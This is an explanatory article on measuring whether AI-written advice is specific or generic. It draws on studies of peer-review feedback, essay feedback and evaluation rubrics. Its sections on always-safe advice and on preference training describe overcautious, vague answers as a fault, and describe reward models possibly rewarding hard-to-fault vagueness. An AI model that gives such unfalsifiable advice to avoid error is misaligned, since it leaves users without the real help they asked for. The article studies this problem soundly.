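# Measuring whether AI advice is specific or generic

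## What makes advice specific, and why is generic advice hard to fault?

An AI assistant is a language model, a program trained to predict text, that has been further trained to answer questions and follow instructions. Many people now use these assistants as advisers. Researchers upload a draft paper and ask what is wrong with it, and students and managers do the same with essays and business plans. The artifact is the work they ask about. Advice is generic if it would fit most artifacts of the same kind equally well.

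Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, compared comments from GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, with those of human reviewers. On machine-learning papers, requests for experiments on more datasets were 2.19 times as common in GPT-4's comments as in the humans'. The humans were 6.71 times as likely to ask for ablations, experiments that switch off one part of a system to see what it contributes. A good ablation request has to name the part, but a request for more datasets suits nearly any paper in the field, and few authors could call it wrong. Of 308 researchers who tried the GPT-4 system on their own papers, 57.4% found the feedback helpful or very helpful, but only 31.3% thought it at least about as specific as peer reviewers' comments.

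### A test plan and three suggestions

Suppose a small company has built a chatbot to answer customers' questions about refunds and deliveries. Before releasing it, the developers write a half-page test plan. They will ask the chatbot 40 questions, have two colleagues mark each answer right or wrong, and release it if at least 30 answers are right. They note in the plan that 12 of the 40 questions come from the list they used to tune the chatbot, adjusting it until it answered them correctly.

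Suppose the chatbot correctly answers all 12 questions used to tune it and 18 of the other 28. It passes with 30 out of 40, or 75%. But it got only 64% of the other questions right, which would be about 26 out of 40. Liang and colleagues wanted to avoid the same problem, "testing on the training set", so they used only recent papers, because GPT-4's training data ran to September 2021.

Three suggestions for the plan:

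- The diversity suggestion: "Use more diverse data and watch for edge cases."
- The removal suggestion: "Remove the 12 questions that you also used for tuning."
- The pass-mark suggestion: "Lower the pass mark from 30 to 26, because the 12 reused questions make the test harder."

The diversity suggestion would suit almost any test of any chatbot. The removal and pass-mark suggestions are equally specific, but only the removal suggestion is correct. Reuse makes the test easier, so a lower pass mark would let a worse chatbot pass.

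Specificity is a matter of degree and depends on what one compares the artifact with. The removal suggestion is specific because it would make no sense for most test plans, which do not have 12 recycled questions. It fits every plan that has them, as it should, since two plans with the same flaw deserve the same comment.

### Five properties that come apart

Advice is specific to the degree that it depends on the artifact it was written for and would not fit others. It is informative to the degree that it teaches the reader something they could not have predicted. It is correct if what it asserts or implies is true. It is useful if following it improves the artifact or the decision that depends on the artifact, and safe if following it is unlikely to do harm. The table applies these five properties to the three suggestions and to four more.

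| Suggestion for the test plan | Specific | Informative | Correct | Useful | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use more diverse data and watch for edge cases | no | no | yes | hardly | yes |
| Remove the 12 reused questions | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Lower the pass mark, because reuse makes the test harder | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| "Note that 12 of your 40 questions come from the tuning list" | yes | no | yes | hardly | yes |
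| Report a margin of error with the score | no | to a beginner | yes | yes | yes |
| Try the chatbot on live customers for a week, to collect realistic questions | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Ask the 12 reused questions last, because their position changes the score (each question opens a new conversation) | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

The note about the tuning list is specific to this plan, but it only repeats the developers' own sentence, so they learn nothing from it. The advice about the margin of error applies to every test with a score, yet a developer who has never heard of one learns a good deal from it. Unlike specificity, then, informativeness depends on what the reader already knows.

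The pass-mark suggestion is informative even though it is false, because the usual measures of information do not check for truth. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) measures the information in a factual claim by how far it narrows down the things that fit it. "Born in London" narrows all people down to those born in one city, whether or not it is true of the person being described. Incorrect advice can also be useful. The developers might doubt the pass-mark suggestion, compare the chatbot's scores on old and new questions, and so discover the real problem.

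Researchers who score peer reviews make similar distinctions. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) uses one scale for how explicitly a comment refers to part of the paper and how clearly it identifies the issue there. A second scale measures whether the authors would know what to do next. *RbtAct* (2026) gives a remark such as "improve experiments" the lowest mark on its actionability scale.

Advice can be specific without being valid or helpful. *GoodPoint* (Mun, Jung and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 authors to rate AI comments on their own papers for validity, specificity, helpfulness and the action they would take. Comments from Google's Gemini-3-flash averaged 4.42 out of 5 for specificity but 3.40 for helpfulness, and the authors accepted only 72.3% of them as valid. Many specific comments were therefore wrong or of little help. All four ratings put the study's three models in the same order, with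 the small open model Qwen3-8B last (2.89 for specificity, 2.25 for helpfulness, 41.5% valid). Better advisers tend to score higher on every property, but a single piece of advice that scores well on one may still score badly on the others.

The table doesn't distinguish between advice that is safe for the adviser and advice that is safe for the people it affects. Following the diversity suggestion harms nobody, and nobody will blame the adviser who gave it. That makes it an always-safe recommendation, like "monitor for risks" or "see a doctor". But if it is the only comment the developers get, they go ahead with the flawed test and customers get the worse chatbot. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, states that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'" and lists wishy-washy answers given out of needless caution among the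 faults to avoid. The document describes the company's aims, not how often the models meet them.

### Advice that no observation could contradict

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would show it to be false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Karl Popper* retells his example of a theory that fails this test. One man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another dives in to save the child. A psychoanalyst can explain the first act by repression and the second by sublimation of the same desire. Because the theory can explain any behavior, no behavior can count as evidence against it.

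The advice "remove the 12 questions" rests on three claims: that the test and the tuning list share 12 questions, that this overlap inflates the score, and that removing the questions would fix the problem. Advice itself is strictly neither true nor false, but it is falsifiable if some observation about the artifact would show it to be mistaken or unnecessary. Here the developers can compare the two lists, and if they find no question in common, the removal suggestion is unnecessary. The pass-mark suggestion is also falsifiable, and the test results show that it is mistaken. The chatbot got 12 out of 12 on the reused questions and 18 out of 28 on the rest, which is the opposite of what the suggestion implies.

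The advice "consider monitoring the chatbot after release" is hard to fault because no fact about the plan could show it to be out of place. If the chatbot later misinforms customers, monitoring would have caught it, and if it never does, monitoring was still a sensible precaution. The advice doesn't specify what to watch or what result would call for action, and a developer can comply with "consider" by thinking about it for a moment. A more specific version would be "Have someone read 50 refund answers a week, and withdraw the chatbot if more than two are wrong." The developers can check this against their plan and dispute it, for example by replying that they already do it or that the chatbot gives only ten refund answers a week.

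One author in the study by Mun and colleagues complained that a comment from Qwen3-8B was too unspecific to guide a revision of the paper, or even to be judged valid or invalid.

*Applause Lights*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky on the site Read the Sequences, gives a quick check for a related fault, which is to reverse the statement and see whether anyone would say the result. Nobody advises developers to "use less diverse data and ignore edge cases", so the original advice probably told them nothing new. But a developer might argue for "Keep the 12 reused questions", perhaps to check that old mistakes have not returned. The reversal test detects lack of information more than lack of specificity, and some reminders worth giving would also fail it. Yudkowsky allows that an uninformative sentence can introduce a topic or emphasize a proposal, and suspects it only when no specifics follow. Popper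 likewise thought that unfalsifiable claims could be useful. Failing these tests is a reason to ask the adviser for more detail, but does not prove that the advice is worthless.

### Why counting errors rewards vagueness

An evaluator who only counts errors will find none in "consider monitoring". Goren and colleagues write the error count as a formula. Split a text into single claims; the risk is then

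risk = 1 − (number of correct claims ÷ number of all claims).

Text can reach zero risk because its claims are right or because it claims very little. Goren and colleagues give the example of Google's chatbot Bard, which in February 2023 credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system, although the first such pictures were taken nearly two decades earlier. Changing the claim to "The telescope has taken pictures of exoplanets" removes the error, but also some of the information. They therefore also report coverage, which is the information left in the edited text divided by the information in the original. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) found the same trade-off on two sets of factual questions, where making claims less specific made them true more often.

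Replacing only the doubtful claims with vaguer ones can improve accuracy with little loss of specificity. In *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) took 11,705 claims from a language model's answers and replaced doubtful ones with coarser versions, or dropped them if even those lacked support. The share of claims supported by the evidence rose from 92.3% to 98.7%, and the answers kept about 94% of their specificity by the researchers' measure. Vagueness of this kind is justified because the evidence supports the coarse claim and not the fine one. But the share of supported claims is misleading on its own, because an adviser who knows nothing about the artifact could score 100% by making only vague claims.

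Huang and colleagues also propose a score meant to balance the two. A supported claim gets 1 point at full detail and 0.6 in its coarser form, an omitted claim gets nothing, and an unsupported claim loses 1 point. Suppose two advisers each make four suggestions about the test plan. One makes detailed suggestions and gets three right, scoring (3 − 1) ÷ 4 = 0.5. The other makes coarse suggestions that nobody can fault, for a score of 4 × 0.6 ÷ 4 = 0.6. The detailed adviser scores higher only if its error rate is below 20%. The 0.6 is for a factual claim that has lost a detail but kept its core, and "watch for edge cases" has no core to keep. But the result depends heavily on how much credit an evaluator gives coarse statements, and a plain error count gives them full credit.

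### AI judges, reward models and preference training

Reading advice closely takes time and expertise, so researchers often use an AI judge, a language model that scores or compares the answers of other models. The judge gets written instructions, usually with the artifact and the advice. Researchers have to test whether it notices generic advice. Mun and colleagues had a model rewrite good reviewer comments so that each version had one fault. The generic version lost every detail of the paper, and the vague version kept those details but lost the concrete guidance. Other versions became inaccurate, trivial or rude. An AI judge then had to name the fault in each rewrite. It was right for 62.5% of the generic rewrites and at least 94.5% of the rewrites with each of the other faults. Some of the generic rewrites may have been too mild to recognise, since the judge rated their damage at 1.83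 on a scale from 1 to 3, but it recognised nearly all the vague rewrites, which it rated at 1.86.

A reward model does a similar job inside training. It takes a question and an answer and returns a single number for the answer's quality. Developers build one from preference judgments, pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, give the standard formula that links numbers to preferences:

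P(answer A beats answer B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)).

Here r is the reward model's score for an answer. If A and B have equal scores, each is equally likely to be preferred, and if A's score is 2 higher, A is preferred about 88% of the time. The developers fit the reward model so that these probabilities match the judgments they collected. The model learns whatever separates the preferred answers from the rest, which may include features nobody meant to reward.

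Preference training then pushes a language model towards the kinds of answer that people or reward models rate highly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model scores the language model's answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Other methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), train the model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. Either way, training can only discourage generic advice if the judgments penalize it. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements may be penalized less often in the training data because they are "less falsifiable", and that this could train models to favour vague answers.

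### Three ways to measure specificity

The most direct way to measure specificity is to read the advice and rate it. *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing* (2026) uses a five-level scale, from feedback that "could fit almost any essay" to feedback with several concrete references to the essay's content. *FeedEval* (2026) instead calculates the share of feedback sentences that refer to the essay and the share of the essay's sentences that the feedback covers. Reading requires only the artifact and one piece of advice. But the note about the tuning list would score well on measures like *FeedEval*'s even though the developers would learn nothing from it, and human raters are susceptible to the Barnum effect, the tendency to take a description that fits everybody as a description of oneself.

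An evaluator can also reassign finished advice to another artifact. The removal suggestion stops making sense next to a test plan with no recycled questions, while the diversity suggestion fits the new plan as well as it fitted the old one. A swap test checks for that loss of fit. In an identification test, a judge picks the advice that belongs to a given artifact from several candidates. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Schaus and Ronval, 2026) uses an identification test on exam feedback and treats specificity as a necessary condition for usefulness that can be checked at scale without human raters. Specificity is not sufficient, since the pass-mark suggestion would easily pass both tests without being useful. Mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, quantifies the link between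 advice and artifact.

The remaining method is to change the artifact and ask for advice again. If the evaluator deletes the note about the 12 questions, the new advice should no longer include the removal suggestion. If the evaluator changes the 12 to 3, the number in the suggestion should also change to 3. If the adviser recommends removing reused questions with or without the note, the suggestion never depended on the plan, however well it fit. This input-change test requires access to the adviser and an evaluator who knows beforehand which parts of the advice should change and which should stay the same.

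## Can readers and rubrics recognise generic advice?

People who receive advice usually know their artifact well enough to tell whether the advice fits it, but they see only their own advice, so they can't easily tell whether it would fit other people's artifacts just as well. Bertram Forer's *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949) showed how badly this can mislead people.

### Readers who feel addressed

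Forer gave his introductory psychology class a personality test. A week later each student got a description of their personality and rated its accuracy from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect). All the descriptions were identical, and Forer had taken most of the text from an astrology book sold at newsstands. A typical sentence was "Some of your aspirations tend to be rather unrealistic." *The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985) reports an average rating of 4.3. Nobody gave the description less than 2, and only five students gave it less than 4. Lecture slides from the University of Western Ontario put the average in replications from the 1970s and 1980s at 4.2.

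The students may have been right about accuracy. Most people have some unrealistic aspirations, so the sentence was probably true of nearly everyone who read it. Forer wrote that such statements have "universal validity", and compared them to the fact that an animal has two eyes, which is true of every vertebrate and so doesn't help to tell one from another. The fallacy is to take a high accuracy rating as evidence that the test revealed something about the person. An evaluator makes the same mistake by asking authors whether a comment is true of their paper and counting each "yes" as a sign of specific feedback.

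Asking readers directly whether a text is personal doesn't solve the problem, as Lee (2024) found in *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*. The study's 238 participants entered their date and place of birth, took a short personality test and played an investment game with $10,000 of pretend money. Lee told them they would then get personalized predictions of how they would invest, one each from astrology, personality psychology and an AI model, but the predictions were ready before anyone played. A random half read, from all three sources, that they decided rationally and could expect above-average returns. The other half read that they were impulsive and would do worse than average. Everyone rated each prediction on seven-point scales for validity, personalization, reliability and usefulness.

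None of the predictions used any information about the reader, so all of them deserved the lowest mark for personalization. Yet participants rated the flattering predictions as significantly more personalized, valid, reliable and useful than the unflattering ones. This may be because most people think of themselves as rational and the flattering predictions matched that self-image. An analytic style of thinking had no significant effect on how much people believed the predictions.

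Both experiments gave people a text about themselves and misled them about where it came from. Authors can check a comment against their paper, so they should be harder to fool. Praise also does not always persuade readers. In *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 wrote six versions of feedback for each possible answer to seven biology questions, and 321 high-school students rated what they received. One version added praise and encouragement, but more than half of the texts in that version contained no concrete guidance on what to revise. Students trusted it less than the plain version (the odds that they fully agreed it was trustworthy were 42% lower), and fewer of them corrected their answer after reading it.

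Students did not rate a version with concrete revision steps and checklists significantly differently from the plain version on any of six criteria, but they corrected their answers significantly less often with it. The comparison is not quite fair to the checklists, because the researchers had excluded 29 texts that gave the answer away, and nine of those were checklist versions. Still, the students' ratings alone would not have revealed the difference in corrections.

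Like these readers, each of the 308 researchers who tried GPT-4's comments on their own papers saw the comments on only one paper. An evaluator who wants more than a reader's impression can use raters who have no stake in the artifact and give them a rubric that describes what each score means.

### A five-point scale for essay feedback

*Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing* followed 283 first-year students in Estonia through 13 homework assignments. For each one, a student wrote an essay of 300 to 350 words about a lecture and gave it to a chatbot together with a prompt supplied by the course. The student then wrote a sentence or two on whether the feedback was any use. This produced 2,988 complete sets of essay, feedback and reaction. GPT-5.4 read each essay with its feedback and scored the feedback's specificity on this scale:

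| Score | Description of the feedback |
|---|---|
| 1 | "Could fit almost any essay"; broad praise or vague advice, with little or no clear reference to this one |
| 2 | Touches on the essay's topic, but is mostly reusable |
| 3 | At least one part clearly refers to this essay, while much remains broad |
| 4 | Refers to particular points, arguments or omissions, and tailors the advice to them |
| 5 | Refers to this essay throughout, and would need major changes to fit many others |

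The researchers instructed GPT-5.4 to ignore correctness, overall quality and length when scoring the feedback. It gave 91% of the feedback a 4, 8% a 5 and fewer than 1% a 1, 2 or 3. The students described the feedback as helpful in only 57% of cases, mixed in 34% and unhelpful in 9%. Authors in the study by Mun and colleagues likewise rated AI comments higher for specificity than for helpfulness.

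After the fourth assignment, the course changed its prompt to demand more concrete feedback based on the essay. The share of specificity scores that were 5 rose from 2% to 11%, and the share that were 3 or less fell from 2% to under 1%. An instruction can therefore raise the score, but it is less clear whether it makes feedback more useful. Each extra point of specificity was associated with 20% higher odds that a student found the feedback helpful, but the uncertainty range includes a small decrease. The odds of a complaint that the feedback was generic or repetitive fell by about 39% per point, although the data are also compatible with almost no effect.

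How far can one trust the scores themselves? Two of the researchers checked GPT-5.4's other labels on 25 examples. They agreed with each other on the main theme of a student's reaction in 76% of cases. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. On themes, the two raters agreed 76% of the time, with a kappa of 0.64, which implies a chance agreement of about 33%: (0.76 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33) = 0.64. On helpfulness, they agreed in 88% of cases (κ = 0.78), and GPT-5.4 matched at least one of them in 96%.

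The study includes no such check for specificity. Percentage agreement would not have been enough, because the scores are so lopsided. A rater who gave every text a 4 without reading it would match GPT-5.4 in 91% of cases, with a kappa of 0. The researchers would have needed a good number of generic texts to test whether the scale can detect generic feedback.

### Scoring specificity and actionability separately

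At the upper end of the Estonian scale, a score of 4 requires both references to the essay and tailored advice. Rai and Kovashka (2026), in *Generalizing Sports Feedback Generation by Watching Competitions and Reading Books*, score these two qualities separately. They trained a model to generate coaching comments from four-second video clips of rock climbers.

Their four-point specificity scale rates comments on how they describe a movement. Vague remarks get a 1. Comments that give only details of the movement, or only a judgement of its quality, get a 2, and comments that connect the two get a 3. Comments get a 4 if they also say when or why the problem occurs. For example, the remark that a climber hesitates and takes a shorter step towards a higher hold gets a 3, or a 4 if it adds that the climber therefore loses the momentum needed to grab the hold.

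The three-point actionability scale rates how well advice tells someone what to do next. The basketball comment "The ball's trajectory is too flat" scores 2 because it implies a change but doesn't explain how to make it. Advice to release the ball slightly earlier and follow through higher scores 3. A precise diagnosis without a remedy can therefore score 4 for specificity and 1 for actionability.

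When Rai and Kovashka added the text of a climbing manual to the training data, the model's comments became clearly more actionable but hardly more specific. Rai and Kovashka suggest that specificity depends more on visual information from the video. A single combined score would have shown a moderate improvement without showing that most of it came from actionability.

Specificity was also harder to agree on. Rai and Kovashka each rated the same 30 comments, setting aside those to which a scale didn't apply. On actionability they gave the same score to 11 of 14 comments, with a weighted kappa of 0.60 (weighting counts small disagreements as less serious than large ones). On specificity they gave the same score to only 13 of 24, with a weighted kappa of 0.28. Most of the disagreements were by a single point, but the raters had designed the scale themselves and studied extensive examples first.

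An AI rater can't do much better than the human scores it has to match. Rai and Kovashka averaged the two human ratings of each comment and counted the AI's score as correct if it was within half a point of that average. GPT-4o-mini's specificity scores were correct for 70.8% of comments and its actionability scores for 85.7%. For Phi-4, a smaller open model, the figures were 37.5% and 64.2%. The rule is lenient where the humans disagreed. If one gave a 3 and the other a 4, the average is 3.5, so the AI is counted as correct if it gives either score.

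A detailed comment can also be about the wrong thing, so detail is evidence of specificity only if the rater checks it against the artifact. Given a clip of a climber removing chalk from their hands, a version of the model trained only on basketball and soccer commented that "the ball is too far behind the hand", and that this made the hand open and affected the direction of the shot. A rater who had only the words would have to give this comment a 4, because it includes a movement, a judgement of quality and a cause.

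### Counting references to the essay

*FeedEval* builds that check into the measure. It defines the specificity of essay feedback as explicit reference to relevant parts of the essay, and calculates it in four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads an essay with its feedback and extracts the passages of the essay that the feedback quotes.
2. Faithfulness is the share of feedback sentences that refer to the essay.
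3. Coverage is the share of essay sentences to which the feedback refers.
4. The specificity score is the F1 score of the two, a kind of average that is high only if both are high: F1 = 2 × faithfulness × coverage ÷ (faithfulness + coverage).

Suppose the chatbot developers' test plan has 20 sentences, and an adviser writes five sentences about it. Four of the adviser's sentences refer to the plan, and together they address six of its sentences. Faithfulness is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80 and coverage is 6 ÷ 20 = 0.30, so the score is 2 × 0.80 × 0.30 ÷ 1.10 = 0.44. The table compares this advice with two other pieces of advice on the same plan.

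| Advice | Faithfulness | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five sentences, four of which refer to the plan | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| "Remove the 12 questions that you also used for tuning", and nothing else | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Sixteen sentences, each of which quotes a different sentence of the plan and adds "consider explaining this in more detail" | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

The removal suggestion is the most valuable of the three but gets by far the lowest score because it deals with only one sentence of the plan. Broad coverage may be a reasonable aim for a teacher's feedback on a whole essay, but it is not one for advice in general, since the best comment on a plan with one serious flaw may be a single sentence about that flaw.

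The researchers had GPT-4o use the formula to score three versions of feedback for each essay, then trained a small language model, their final evaluator, to prefer the version with the higher score. To test both, they asked three education experts to pick the more specific of two pieces of feedback on the same essay. GPT-4o's scores matched the experts' choices in 89.2% of cases (κ = 0.72), and the small model, which is cheaper to run, matched them in 82.0% (κ = 0.52). GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had instructions but no special training, agreed with the experts in 73% to 78% of cases. These agreement rates are much higher than those for rock climbing, partly because it is easier to say which of two texts is more specific than to rate each on a scale.

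The feedback that *FeedEval* selects also seems more useful for revising essays. Experts rated high-scoring feedback 4.67 out of 5 for usefulness in revision, against 1.30 for low-scoring feedback. When a small language model revised 300 essays with each kind, the experts preferred the revision based on high-scoring feedback in 70.3% of comparisons. But *FeedEval*'s scores averaged specificity with helpfulness and validity, so specificity may explain little of the advantage. Students might also respond to the feedback differently from a language model.

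### An AI agent against vague peer reviews

The largest test of a specificity rubric took place at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference, where an AI system tried to improve generic advice written by people. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that read each new review together with the submitted paper. About an hour after the review was posted, the agent sent the reviewer private suggestions, which the reviewer could ignore.

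The agent looked for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Its instructions on vagueness defined a good comment as one that says where in the paper the problem occurs, states it explicitly, explains why it matters, and gives an example of both the problem and what would solve it. If a reviewer claimed that a paper lacked novelty, the agent was to ask for the closest earlier work. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 drafted suggestions independently, and further calls to the same model merged the drafts, removed errors and nitpicking, and formatted the result.

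Feedback had to pass four automated reliability tests before it was posted. They rejected feedback that merely praised the reviewer, addressed the paper's authors instead of the reviewer, restated the reviewer's comment or had the wrong format. If a set of suggestions failed, the agent tried once more, and if that failed too, it posted nothing. More than 96% passed. None of the tests checked whether a suggestion would apply equally well to any review.

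Thakkar and colleagues divided the papers at random into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews would get feedback. That put 22,467 reviews in the feedback group and 22,364 in the control group. The agent found nothing to improve in 2,692 of the selected reviews, and its feedback on another 829 failed the reliability tests, so 18,946 reviews received suggestions. Of these, 26.6% were revised, compared with 9.4% in the control group. This comparison leaves out the selected reviews that got no feedback, but even if none of those were revised, the rate for the whole feedback group was 22.4%, which is 13 percentage points higher than in the control group. Because the assignment was random, the feedback must have caused most of that difference.

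It is harder to say how much the reviews improved. Reviews in the feedback group grew by 21 words on average, against 7 in the control group. Authors' replies to reviews in the feedback group were 6% longer, and the papers' acceptance rate did not change significantly. Longer reviews are not necessarily more specific, so two AI researchers compared old and new versions without knowing which was which. They preferred the new version in 89 of 100 cases, but all 100 reviews came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. Across all 69,836 suggestions, reviewers adopted fewer than 18%, as counted by a language model that agreed with human labels 92% of the time. *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, the organisers' summary by Zou and Thakkar, presents the result as an improvement in 89% of cases without mentioning how the 100 reviews were chosen. Thakkar and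 colleagues do not report how often the two researchers agreed with each other.

Some reviewers found the AI agent's advice on their reviews generic. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 51 reviewers and interviews with nine. On a seven-point scale, the reviewers rated the suggestions slightly above neutral for relevance (4.51), but their ratings for actionability (4.22) and constructiveness (3.88) did not differ significantly from neutral. One interviewee compared the feedback to a checklist. Another objected that an instruction to be more detailed should explain how. A third had asked for an additional experiment and explained why, and the agent advised him to ask the authors why they hadn't done it. The survey probably reached unusually engaged reviewers, since 57% of them had revised their reviews, about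 twice the rate in the trial.

The complaints make sense given how the agent worked. In many of its suggestions, it opened with a phrase such as "To make this feedback more actionable" and then asked for specifics, examples or references. Such a request fits any vague comment, but it can still be the right thing to say because the reviewer may know the missing details. One reviewer had written only that several theorems needed a strong assumption. When the agent responded with a generic request for concrete examples, the reviewer made the criticism specific by naming two earlier papers that went beyond the assumption and pointing to an appendix in one of them.

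### Advice that quotes the artifact and stays generic

Another revision from the same experiment is less convincing. A reviewer had complained that a paper tested its method only on image classification. The agent suggested a question about how the "visual memory approach" might be adapted to object detection or segmentation, and what challenges would arise. The reviewer copied it into the review. The question names the paper's method and the authors can answer it, but with the method's name changed, it would suit almost any paper on image classification.

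The main weakness of judging specificity by reading is that advice can quote the artifact and still contain only recommendations that would suit anyone. For example, the developers might receive this advice on their test plan: "You set the pass mark at 30 out of 40. Consider explaining this choice in more detail. You have two colleagues marking each answer. Consider whether this is robust enough." The quoted details are correct, but both recommendations would suit any plan. A rater using the Estonian scale could easily give this advice a 4 because it refers to particular points. *FeedEval*'s formula would score it higher than the removal suggestion. The ICLR checklist is stricter because it also requires a reason and an example of a solution, but an adviser can supply a stock reason such as "so that readers can follow your argument".

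The opposite error also occurs. A measure that counts quotations would miss specific advice such as "Report the score on old and new questions separately", which quotes nothing from the plan but depends on the fact that some questions are old.

Raters can guard against both errors by scoring the recommendation apart from the text around it. One way is to cross out everything that only repeats the artifact and read what remains. "Consider explaining this choice in more detail" still makes sense without the sentence about the pass mark and would fit any plan that contains a choice, while the removal suggestion loses its meaning without the reused questions. Raters would often differ in these judgements, as the low agreement on specificity in the climbing study suggests. They would also still have to imagine other artifacts that the advice might fit. GPT-5.4 faced the same difficulty with the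 top score on the Estonian scale, because it had to decide whether feedback would fit "many other essays" while looking at only one.

The Estonian students, by contrast, had read a series of feedback paragraphs. The course prompt was much the same every week, telling the chatbot to look for personal connections, judge how deeply the student had reflected and end with an open question. Feedback that followed this prompt could quote a new essay each time but keep recommending deeper reflection. After the course revised the prompt, GPT-5.4's specificity scores rose, as intended. But at the same specificity score and assignment number, the odds that a student complained of generic or repetitive feedback were about 2.4 times as high as before. The revised prompt may have made the feedback more formulaic, or the students may have had more of it to compare by then. In either case, GPT-5.4 could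 not detect the sameness the students noticed, because it was given only one essay and its feedback at a time.

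## Can advice be matched to the artifact it was written for?

GPT-5.4 scored the essay feedback one text at a time. An evaluator who has many artifacts, each with its own advice, can instead check whether a piece of advice fits another artifact just as well as the one it was written for. This comparison doesn't need new advice or access to the adviser, but it needs a reliable way to judge how well advice fits an artifact.

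### GPT-4's comments next to the wrong paper

The swap test for AI feedback goes back to Liang and colleagues, who wanted to know whether GPT-4 merely wrote comments that apply to many papers. They had its comments on 3,096 papers from 15 Nature-family journals and 1,709 papers submitted to ICLR, along with the human reviews of the same papers. They used the human reviews to measure fit:

1. GPT-4 reduces every review, human or AI, to a list of criticisms.
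2. GPT-4 compares its own list with one human reviewer's list and pairs the criticisms that make the same point. It rates the similarity of each pair from 5 (somewhat related) to 10 (identical), and only pairs with a rating of at least 7 count.
3. The hit rate is the share of GPT-4's criticisms that have a partner in the human's list.

On average, 30.85% of GPT-4's criticisms of a Nature-family paper matched those of an individual reviewer, as did 39.23% of its criticisms of an ICLR paper. Two human reviewers of the same paper agreed about as often (28.58% and 35.25%).

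The null hypothesis was that GPT-4's comments are mostly generic, so the hit rate should hardly fall when the researchers compared its comments on one paper with the human reviews of another. A comment on a physics paper might not match the reviews of a medical paper simply because the subjects differ, so for the Nature-family papers they swapped only within the same journal and broad category, such as biological or physical sciences. For ICLR, they chose any other paper from the same year.

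After the swap, the hit rate fell from 30.85% to 0.43% for the Nature-family journals and from 39.23% to 3.91% for ICLR. Liang and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's feedback is specific to the paper. The drop strongly supports this for the comments that match a reviewer's. But ICLR kept about a tenth of its original hit rate, compared with about a seventieth for the Nature-family journals. ICLR papers are all about machine learning, so a stock request for more datasets or clearer writing can match a review of an unrelated paper.

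Authors who tried the system on their own papers were less convinced. Of these, 31.3% thought its feedback was at least about as specific as peer reviewers' comments, and 32.9% found it less specific than many reviewers' comments but more specific than some. The remaining 36% or so did not rate it as more specific than even some reviewers' comments. One participant called the reasons it gave for rejecting a paper "too vague and not domain specific". Liang and colleagues describe the system's difficulty in producing specific and actionable feedback as its most important limitation.

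### Comments that match nobody

The swap test and the survey can both be right, because the swap test covers only some of the comments. Of GPT-4's criticisms, 42% for the Nature-family journals and 23% for ICLR matched nothing the paper's reviewers raised. These criticisms score zero before the swap, so their score cannot fall.

Suppose two advisers each make ten comments on the chatbot developers' test plan, and three of each adviser's comments match a human expert's. The first adviser's other seven comments are specific points that the expert missed. The second adviser's other seven are stock phrases, such as "watch for edge cases", that the expert didn't bother to write. If the three shared comments are specific, both advisers' hit rates fall from 30% to 0% after a swap, even though most of the second adviser's comments are generic.

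The test also gives extra weight to problems that several readers noticed. GPT-4 made 11.39% of the criticisms that only one reviewer for a Nature-family journal had raised, but 31.67% of those that three or more had raised.

Counting topics at least covers every comment. Liang and colleagues sorted the comments on 500 ICLR papers into 11 topics. GPT-4 commented on the implications of the research 7.27 times as often as humans did, while humans were 10.69 times as likely to comment on novelty. A request to discuss implications suits nearly any paper, whereas a good comment on novelty has to name earlier work. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) sorted weaknesses into 14 themes and found a similar imbalance in newer models. Criticism of weak comparisons with baselines (the existing methods a new one is tested against) was particularly common in the AI reviews.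 But a frequent criticism may be correct each time if many papers do make weak comparisons.

An AI reviewer's criticism can be specific to a paper even if no human reviewer made a similar one. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 Nature-family papers. About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms had no similar human one. The AI reviewers could read the papers' code, and one objected that a calculation might fail when two training examples were nearly identical, quoting the line where this would happen. That criticism would make no sense for most papers, whether or not a human also raised it. The scientists rated correctness, significance and evidence but not specificity, so the study doesn't show how many of the unmatched criticisms were generic.

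Kim and colleagues also found that AI reviewers of the same paper overlapped with each other far more than human reviewers did (21.0% against 3.1%). The AI reviewers may have noticed the same real problems or made the same stock comments. Comparing one AI reviewer's comments with another's on a different paper could show which. It would also reveal stock comments that only AI reviewers make, which a comparison with human reviews misses.

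### Topic words and strict matching

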